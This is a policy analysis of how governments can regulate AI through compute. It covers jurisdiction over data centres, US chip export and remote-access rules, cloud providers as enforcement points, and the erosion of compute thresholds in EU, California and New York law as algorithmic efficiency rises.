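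Hawkins and colleagues say that a country has more sovereignty when domestic companies run the data centres on its territory. In their study, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet this condition, but the nine providers they studied all come from those places, so no other country could have met it. They acknowledge that smaller local providers may add useful capacity elsewhere.

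### How many governments would it take?

Under each test, one government can apply its law to most of the world's AI compute. The figures below combine several estimates made with different methods, so they are accurate to within a few percentage points at best.

| Test | United States alone | United States and China | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 72% | about 82% | about 18%, in many countries |
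| Owner's nationality | at least 78% | at least 83% | up to 17%, mostly with unlisted owners |
| Chip vendor's nationality | about 97% of tracked chips | almost all | chips from untracked vendors |

The second row adds SpaceX and CoreWeave to the five hyperscalers. The third row is calculated from China's holdings. Chinese companies own a little over a million H100-equivalents, of which about 400,000 are Nvidia chips bought through official channels. Most of the rest come from Huawei, so Huawei's chips make up about 3% of the world total. American vendors supply nearly all the other chips worldwide.

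The ownership row doesn't fully show whose law applies, because a company can operate hardware that someone else owns. Richardson and colleagues therefore estimated American legal reach from operators. They added the 54% of the world's capacity located in the United States to the 48% of the remaining 46% that American companies operate, for a total of 76%. However, the 54% covers large data centres of all kinds, including those with few AI chips. Using Epoch AI's newer figure of 72% for the United States, and assuming that American companies operate 48% of the 18% outside the United States and China, the total is about 81%. This is close to the ownership figure, which is some reassurance, although both calculations depend on rough inputs.

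The United States and China would need other governments to take part only to reach more than about 82% of AI compute by territory. Nobody has published a reliable ranking of those other countries by working AI chips, so the number needed to reach, say, 95% is unknown. The nine cloud providers alone have AI chips in 31 countries besides the United States and China. American law could reach about half of the compute in such countries through the companies that operate it, if those companies complied and the host countries didn't object.

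The remaining 18% of the world's AI compute was about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, twice as much as OpenAI was using. No single developer could easily gather all of it, because it belongs to many owners and much of it is already in use, but a developer wouldn't need it all. Epoch AI estimates that 1 million H100-equivalents could support dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, and better software reduces the number of chips each run requires.

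## Where can governments exert control through compute, and how do borders limit them?

Jurisdiction over a data centre is useful to a government only if there is someone it can order to refuse a sale, hand over records or cut off a customer. The standard case that compute offers this kind of hold is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues. They argue that compute has four properties that the other ingredients of AI mostly lack:

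- It is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power.
- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it.
- It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, with only one or a few companies at several steps.

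Algorithms do badly on most of these. Anyone who downloads a paper can copy the algorithm in it at almost no cost, while a chip that one developer is using isn't available to another. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government, which tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Researchers' talent is also hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how governments can control it.

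"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024) describes how governments could use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, to influence who gets to develop it, and to enforce rules. Its proposals range from reporting large training runs to making chips that a regulator could disable remotely. Its 19 authors disagree about which proposals would be desirable, and some of the proposals need basic research first.

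The argument for governing AI through compute is much stronger for training than for use. A single copy of a trained model runs on relatively little hardware, so finding every copy is very hard. Sastry and colleagues take this as a reason to regulate development, before copies can spread. They also recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, which protects privacy but means that compute controls will not cover some dangerous uses.

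### Chip-making equipment and factories

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Netherlands can refuse ASML an export licence, and Taiwan can inspect TSMC's factories.

The United States has neither power, but it claims authority over many foreign-made goods through its foreign direct product rules. Under these rules, a company that makes an item abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment may need an American licence to sell it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, tightened its restrictions on chip-making equipment in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS (2024) then extended the foreign direct product rules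 and added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

BIS, an American agency, also makes chip factories do some of its enforcement, which in effect lets it decide whose designs a factory in Taiwan can make. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for factories and for the companies that package chips. A factory has to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has a trusted status or the factory can rebut the presumption in another permitted way. BIS narrowed those other ways in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers based outside certain countries can't qualify as "authorized". Israel isn't one of those countries, so Israeli designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

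American control over chip-making equipment still depends on allies. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the proposed Match Act would pressure them to restrict both sales and maintenance of these tools for China. Maintenance gives the supplier's government some influence over machines that have already left the country, while chips need much less help from their maker after delivery.

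### Chip sales

The US government can require American companies and foreign resellers to get a licence before they supply advanced AI chips. Since November 2023, whether a sale needs a licence has depended partly on where the buyer has its headquarters, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In May 2026 BIS confirmed that this test covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). "D:5" is the group of countries under an American arms embargo, which includes China. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the requirement by buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore.

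In its last days, the Biden administration tried to go much further with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have required licences worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and would have controlled the weights of some advanced models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, buyers who accepted security conditions would have had access to the large clusters of chips needed to train the best models.

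Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. In the same announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using certain Huawei chips could violate American export controls. BIS did not formally rescind and replace the rule until 18 months later, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

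Meanwhile, the administration relaxed its policy on sales to China. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licensing chips of the H200 class, which are older than Nvidia's best. Shipments to China and Macau can't delay American orders or exceed half of what the seller ships of the same product for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS can't inspect a data centre in China without Beijing's consent, so its main sanction if a buyer ignores this condition is to refuse the next licence. The new policy had produced few sales by August 2026, when Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero, according to The Standard.

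In the Gulf, the United States can grant or refuse access to chips company by company. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for the Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved companies. It also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes Saudi Arabia.

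The rule also adds licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS considers the risk of unlawful diversion higher than normal in these countries, and diversion weakens any control that depends on knowing who has the chips. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, which should increase American operators' share of foreign compute over time.

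### Renting abroad

Until recently, Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could apparently rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as controls on China tightened. Data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its rules didn't cover supplying computing power, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer.

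The November rule ends this, at least on paper. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its main test. Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give companies from China or another embargoed country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so

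12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Running at 40% of peak speed, that many chips would take about four months to perform the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations in DeepSeek-V3's training run, and more than two years to perform those in GPT-4's. The rule puts the largest training runs out of reach, but a Chinese developer could still rent enough compute in one place to train a fairly capable model.

The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the limit needs authorisation even if it bought its chips lawfully for another purpose. BIS expects sellers to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before shipping.

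Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't could lose access to future chips. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter licensing on governments that tolerate evasion. These threats are a strong incentive for anyone who wants to keep buying American chips, but a much weaker one for an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

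The rule's legal basis is doubtful. BIS says that renting computing power from third countries to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice on cloud computing. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it explicit power over such services. If BIS needed that bill, a court could find that the current rule exceeds its authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*.

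| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters test (2023) | Requires licences for chips sold to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Worldwide licensing and controls on some model weights | BIS never enforced it and has rescinded it |
| H200 rule (January 2026) | Allows conditional sales to China | Almost no revenue by August |
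| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Restricts large-scale renting to Chinese-headquartered companies | In force, open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Explicit power over remote access | Passed the House but not the Senate |
| Chip Security Act | Chipmakers track where advanced chips are | Bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Congress reviews changes to export rules | Bill |

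Some lawmakers want to attach their proposals to the annual defence bill. Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Export controls are imprecise because they mostly determine who gets chips and leave open what people do with them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a more precise approach in which compute providers help enforce AI rules, much as banks have to identify customers and act against illegal payments. Regulators would have far fewer companies to supervise than they do in banking, because few can host frontier training.

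A provider would secure customers' models against theft, record how much compute each customer used, verify that customers are complying with the rules, and restrict access for those that aren't.

Heim and colleagues think most of this is technically feasible. Providers already know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. They could probably also use technical data to tell a large training run from large-scale use of a finished model, and to estimate how many operations the run took. They can't check what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a required safety test, without access to its code and data. Techniques that would let a customer prove such things without revealing anything else need more research.

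Only parts of the proposal exist in American law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the government to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule brings back some of the same duties for a narrower purpose.

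| Job | What American law requires |
|---|---|
| Secure | Protection for certain health and defence data, with no equivalent general duty for model weights |
| Record | Evidence of customer checks where controlled chips go to a foreign data centre |
| Verify | Checks on whether owners in China or another embargoed country control a customer |
| Enforce | No large-scale service to those customers without a licence |

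These duties mostly concern the customer's nationality, so an American or European developer that ignored safety rules would pass every check. The main exception to this focus on nationality is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. A provider that relies on it has to know something about the workload as well as the customer. A company like ByteDance might be free to rent thousands of chips to choose which videos to show, but need a licence to train a frontier language model on the same chips. It is unclear whether providers can reliably tell the two uses apart when a customer has a reason to disguise one as the other.

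Reporting is also weak. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a June bill that would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Reporting would be voluntary, so the least careful providers could choose not to report anything.

Developers are the last point of control. Their home governments can demand documents, require tests or forbid a release, and governments elsewhere can set conditions for selling in their markets. Several existing duties for developers depend on how much compute they used in training. Heim and colleagues argue that a company that trains models in its own data centres shouldn't be exempt from the duties of a provider just because it calls the work internal. With such an exemption, the rules would not cover Google and Meta.

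### One service, four governments

Suppose an Indian developer rents servers in Malaysia from an American cloud company and uses them to run a chatbot for customers in Germany. India, Malaysia and Germany each have some claim to regulate the service, and the United States has one through the cloud company.

| Government | Obtain records | Stop the service | Inspect the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
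| India | From the developer | Can order the developer to withdraw it | Needs Malaysia's consent |
| United States | From the cloud company, even if it stores them in Malaysia | Can order the company to drop the customer if a sanction or export rule applies | Needs Malaysia's consent |
| Malaysia | From the cloud company's local business | Can order the data centre to stop | Yes |
| Germany | From the developer, as a condition of selling in the EU | Can ban it from the German market | Needs Malaysia's consent |

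Cloud providers and developers hold different records. The cloud provider knows who paid and how many chips ran, but may not be able to see what the model was doing on them. The developer knows what the model does but has more reason to hide problems. A regulator would probably need a second government's help to check the developer's account against the provider's.

Stopping the service is harder than it looks from the table. Germany can bar the developer from its market, but the servers will keep running for customers elsewhere. India can order the developer to withdraw if it still has staff or assets there. Malaysia can act on the servers directly, but the developer could restart quickly if it has copies of the model elsewhere. The United States needs a specific legal reason to act against an Indian customer. The November rule would provide one if the developer rented more than about 760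 H100s' worth of compute and its ultimate parent were Chinese.

Only Malaysia can send inspectors to sites in Malaysia without another government's permission. US Commerce Department agents investigating a company in Singapore could make on-site checks because Singapore cooperated. They carried out the checks together with Singapore's law enforcement, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

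Conflicts are most likely over records. If Washington demands data that include German users' conversations, a US court order isn't enough under EU data protection law unless an international agreement supports it. There may be other legal grounds for the transfer. Malaysian confidentiality law might also prevent disclosure. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate with the host countries over these conflicts, as it has in earlier disputes about access to data.

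A similar conflict could arise if the US government ordered the company to cut off the customer while a Malaysian court ordered it to honour the contract. An American company would probably obey the US government, since its management and most of its assets are in the United States. Malaysia would have an equally valid legal claim but less power to enforce it.

### How each group makes control harder

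Developers make control through compute harder mainly because they can move their work. A developer that rents computing power can change providers, train a model in one country and run it in another, or split one training run across several sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on chips in more than one data centre. If one company operates all the sites, it can add up the compute, and a government with authority over that company can ask for the total. But if unrelated companies in different countries operate them, each company may see only a moderately large customer.

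Training across unrelated sites has worked at a much smaller scale. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. At six operations per parameter per token, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/8,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. The example is two years old, so it is only a lower bound on what is possible now. The November rule covers such cases by counting "linked data centers" as one if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on how this would work, since it isn't obvious which of a large operator's sites BIS would add together.

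Running a model is even easier to spread out than training it. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that customer checks suit training, where large, identifiable customers commit to long jobs. A provider that serves finished models handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software. Monitoring these requests would also reveal far more about ordinary users than a record of who rented a cluster does.

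Cloud companies face a different problem because they would have to police their best customers. Amazon and Google both rent computing power to Anthropic and are its close partners, and Google is also a rival developer. A provider that reports a large customer risks losing it to one that doesn't. Heim and colleagues think many countries would need to adopt their scheme, or developers would move to places with weaker oversight.

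Chip suppliers are also setting their own rules. Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to Mint. It also plans to require some foreign cloud companies to use its location-tracking technology. These policies can take effect faster than a law, but Nvidia can drop them when its interests change. The 50% limit is a strange test of risk, because a large data centre could meet it and still rent far more than 760 H100s to a Chinese developer.

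Compute is harder to control because governments have competing goals. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the United States as committed both to spreading American technology around the world and to keeping sensitive technology from threatening its security. Within two years the United States announced worldwide licensing, abandoned it, opened a route for sales to China and then restricted renting in third countries. A foreign government planning a data centre that will run for a decade can't count on the current terms. Host countries also want the investment, so they have little reason to scrutinise the customers.

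All this gives other countries a reason to find suppliers that Washington doesn't control. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the main problems with governing through compute. It has been slow because Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, but every new restriction makes such suppliers somewhat more attractive.

### The case that few points are enough

Borders may still matter much less than the number of countries with data centres suggests, because American law can reach most of the world's AI compute by any of the usual tests. In Richardson and colleagues' data on AI projects outside the United States, every project with chip information used American designs. The machines and factories that produce those chips are mostly in a few places friendly to the United States. A government could learn about nearly all of the world's largest training runs by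 getting answers from perhaps a dozen companies, most of them American.

Richardson and colleagues suggest that authority over cloud operators may be the United States' most far-reaching tool for influencing AI abroad after export controls. The two tools complement each other. Export controls work mainly on future chips, while an operator can act on chips that are already running. If foreign buyers eventually buy chips from other suppliers, American operators could still be running many of their data centres.

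This counter-case is largely right about frontier training. Outside China, a developer could hardly assemble hundreds of thousands of advanced chips without an American supplier or operator knowing, even if it spread them over several countries. But the United States holds almost all of this control. Germany or India could use the same few points of control only if Washington agreed to share what it learned or act on their behalf. Under current law, the United States uses them mostly to keep compute from China, with little attention to whether anyone's models are safe.

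These few points of control also become much less useful once a developer releases a model's weights, because people can then run the model on hardware that no large cloud company operates. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen, but Ansari rated none of the methods adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

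## What happens to a compute threshold in law as efficiency rises?

A government that wants developers to test and report on their most dangerous models needs a way to decide which models those are. Lawmakers have mostly chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. These thresholds are set in physical compute, the C in E = S × C, because developers can measure it. But the danger depends on what a model can do, which is more closely related to effective compute, E, than to C. As software efficiency, S, rises, developers can build an equally dangerous model with less C, and eventually that model will fall below a fixed threshold.

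Meanwhile, the largest developers keep increasing C, so more models cross the same threshold every year. A fixed threshold can therefore miss some dangerous models while also covering models that are not among the most advanced.

### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act uses two compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU.

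Neither figure alone decides how a model is classified. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP isn't general-purpose, because it can do only one narrow task. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, and the Commission can designate a model below that figure if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. The guidelines call training compute an imperfect proxy but a practical one, because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate.

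California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the enacted text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act now uses the same compute and revenue tests but covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). Enforcement of the RAISE Act begins in January 2027.

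| Law | Training compute | Main duties | Extra duties for large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | over 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | over 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | None |
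| California SB 53 | over 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | over 10²⁶ operations | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Similar, plus registration with the state |

The compute thresholds in these laws don't count inference. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or make many attempts. The second model would fall below both the California threshold and the EU's systemic-risk threshold, even though it could do the same things in use.

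### Fine-tuning and distillation

California's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. Developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, which a law that counted only pre-training would leave out.

The rules are looser when one company modifies another's model. In the EU, the second company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model the size of Grok 4, that would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, far more than the systemic-risk threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* instead gives a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic-risk models, presumably for cases where the original figure is unknown. Under SB 53, a company probably doesn't become a frontier developer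 by fine-tuning someone else's model, because the definition depends on how much compute the company itself has used or intends to use.

Rules based on the amount of compute used to modify a model can miss large gains in capability. Suppose someone takes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 1% of that compute on a post-training technique equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, which is within the usual range. The total rises to about 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the EU's threshold, but on the tasks where the technique helps, the model performs like one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

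Distillation causes a similar problem. DistilBERT took 3% as much compute to train as its teacher, and at that ratio the student of a 10²⁶ FLOP model would take only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To address this, the original Senate text of New York's RAISE Act treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, however little compute the distillation took. The version the legislature passed added a minimum of $5 million in compute costs (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025).

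Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether New York's final amendments kept the distillation clause. National Law Review lists distilled models among those covered, while Gluck finds that the definition now matches California's, which doesn't mention distillation. Gluck is probably right, because she compared the two laws section by section, whereas National Law Review describes the amendments as not yet enacted. If she is, New York has dropped the only one of these provisions aimed directly at distillation. The clause would have been hard to enforce, since a developer that trained on a rival's outputs without permission would have little reason to admit it.

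### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

If software efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁵/gⁿ FLOP after n years. The table shows this for yearly gains of 3x, 6x and 10x, all within the range of published estimates.

| Years from now | 3x a year | 6x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
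| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² | 10²² |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 10²¹ |

If efficiency rises 3x a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, enough to count as a systemic risk under EU rules, would take 1.2 × 10²³ in four years, barely enough to count as general-purpose. At 6x a year, it would take 7.7 × 10²¹, which is below both EU thresholds. A Chinese company can rent roughly 760 H100s in one place without triggering the American remote-access rule. Those chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, five days for 1.2 × 10²³, and seven hours for 7.7 × 10²¹.

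These figures describe catch-up progress, so they matter only if the capability that others catch up to is dangerous. GPT-4, the first model known to have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, finished training in 2022. If efficiency rises 3x a year, reproducing it four years later would take about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, but hardly anyone would now consider such a model a serious threat. The same fall in required compute would be much more worrying for a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

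A compute threshold would erode more slowly if efficiency gains are smaller in smaller training runs. Suppose four years of progress are worth 81x in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the gain halves with every tenfold reduction in compute. Matching what a 10²⁵ FLOP run could achieve at the start would then take about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10²³, because the gain at that scale is only 29x. This correction applies to rates measured in large training runs. Direct measurements of the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability already include the effect. Better data and distillation may favour small models, which would speed up the erosion.

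A threshold set in dollars erodes even faster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, used a training cost of $100 million as a threshold. The amount of compute a dollar buys grows about 1.5x a year, so if software efficiency also improves 3x a year, the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 4.5 each year. After four years, a $100 million model would cost about $240,000 to reproduce.

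### Large developers get there first

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lets developers get the same capability for less money, and the performance effect lets them get more capability for the same money. In their illustration, a large developer reaches "Capability X" first, followed by a medium-sized developer and then an individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large developer has capabilities that the other two can't reach.

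Invented numbers can illustrate how long each step could take. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP with this year's methods, and everyone's compute stays constant.

| Compute for one training run | Wait if efficiency rises 3x a year | Wait if it rises 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 10²³ FLOP | 8.4 years | 4 years |

If efficiency rises 3x a year, regulators would have about two years between the first developer's success and the second's. If the largest developer also increased its physical compute fivefold a year, it would succeed in about ten months, and the gap would grow to more than three years. A threshold that covers only the largest training runs is therefore useful for finding a danger early, though it can't stop the danger from spreading later.

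This example assumes that each developer has to train its own model and that better methods reach everyone at once. Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions. Leading developers increasingly keep their methods secret, which slows the spread. But others can get a capability much sooner if the leader releases the model's weights or a spy steals them. Distillation is slower than downloading the weights, but it works even if the leader doesn't release them.

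In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old and relies on benchmarks, which may miss weaknesses in real work. It also can't include models that companies use only internally. But if the lag for a dangerous capability were close to three months, the two years in the example would be far too optimistic.

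Some dangerous models may use far too little compute to reach a threshold. Pilz and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. They worry that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A general compute threshold low enough to cover such tools would also cover a huge number of harmless models.

### More models above the line

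Growth in physical compute creates the opposite problem for regulators. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed different compute thresholds. They projected that total AI compute would grow about 4.1x a year, assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

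| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Over 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Over 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The figures are medians with 90% intervals. The first three rows are running totals and the last counts only new models, but the trends still differ when only new models are counted. In the median forecast, the number of new models above 10²⁵ FLOP rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, while the number near the frontier hardly changes because its threshold rises with the largest run.

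When Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the forecast's median but within its interval. Later checks are much weaker because developers now disclose so little. Informal guesses of slightly over 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest runs of 2026 fit the forecast, but they don't show how many models exceed a given threshold.

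The intervals may also be too narrow. When the researchers tested their method on 2020–2023, every observed count fell within its 90% interval, but this is a weak test because they had used data from those same years to set up the method. The medians are probably too low, since the database includes only notable models. On the other hand, some models above 10²⁵ FLOP carry no duties under EU law because they are never offered in the EU.

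### Could a law use effective compute?

The obvious solution is to write the threshold in terms of effective compute, E. A law could cover any model that would have taken at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train with 2024 methods. A developer with better methods would then reach the threshold with less physical compute.

Companies have also used effective compute in their own safety policies to decide when to test models again. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for new tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute during training. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, called for them at every twofold increase. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months and a twofold increase less than four. Anthropic's 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger for risk-relevant capabilities and added another for six months of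 accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's 2025 revision replaced its trigger with descriptions of the kinds of models and releases that need testing.

A developer can use effective compute to decide when to test a new model because it compares that model with its own previous one. It has the training code and the results of many small experiments, and if it overestimates the increase, it only runs some tests early. A regulator would have to compare companies that use different methods, and some of those companies would have a financial reason to report a low figure.

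Suppose a company reports that it trained a model in 2026 with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anson Ho's 80% interval for efficiency growth is 2x to 50x a year, so two years of progress since 2024 would multiply that figure by between 4 and 2,500, giving an effective compute of between 8 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The regulator couldn't tell whether the model was slightly below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP or 500 times above it. An industry average wouldn't help much, since Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varied about 41-fold even between models from the same developer.

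The regulator could instead ask the company to train small models with its own methods and with the 2024 methods, then compare them. This would require access to the company's most valuable secrets, and the results might be wrong for large runs if the efficiency gains depend on scale. The regulator could also estimate efficiency from the finished model's test scores, but that would already be a capability test, and converting the scores into FLOP would only add error.

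Effective compute does badly on three criteria that SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider when it recommends new definitions. Developers should ideally know before training whether the law will cover them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it.

Physical compute is easier to verify, but regulators don't yet verify it well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that threshold regimes rely on what developers report, with no independent technical check that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Outsiders can tell little either. For GPT-5, Ho and colleagues' estimate of training compute is almost exactly California's threshold of 10²⁶, while Epoch AI's estimates put the final run below 6.4 × 10²⁵.

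### Lowering or raising the threshold

*The Closing Window* argues that a training threshold must fall once developers can build catastrophically dangerous models below it. That follows if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger. But lowering the threshold would quickly bring in many more models. In the 2023 data that Kumar and Manning used, four models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, 19 exceeded 10²⁴ and 54 exceeded 10²³. The last two figures are probably too low, since the database leaves out many smaller models. If the EU lowered its systemic-risk threshold to match a 3x yearly gain in efficiency, after four years it would be close to the 10²³ FLOP that now defines a general-purpose model.

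*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends the opposite, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and rises over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. This keeps the burden on companies that can easily afford it. It also makes sense if the main aim is to learn about new dangers from the developers most likely to encounter them first. The drawback is that the rules stop covering earlier frontier models just as more people become able to build them.

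The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from July of that year, would let a Commerce Department official raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. The official would have to aim for a level that covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. If better algorithms make it possible to train dangerous models with less compute, these criteria would imply a lower threshold, but Congress would have to amend the law to allow one.

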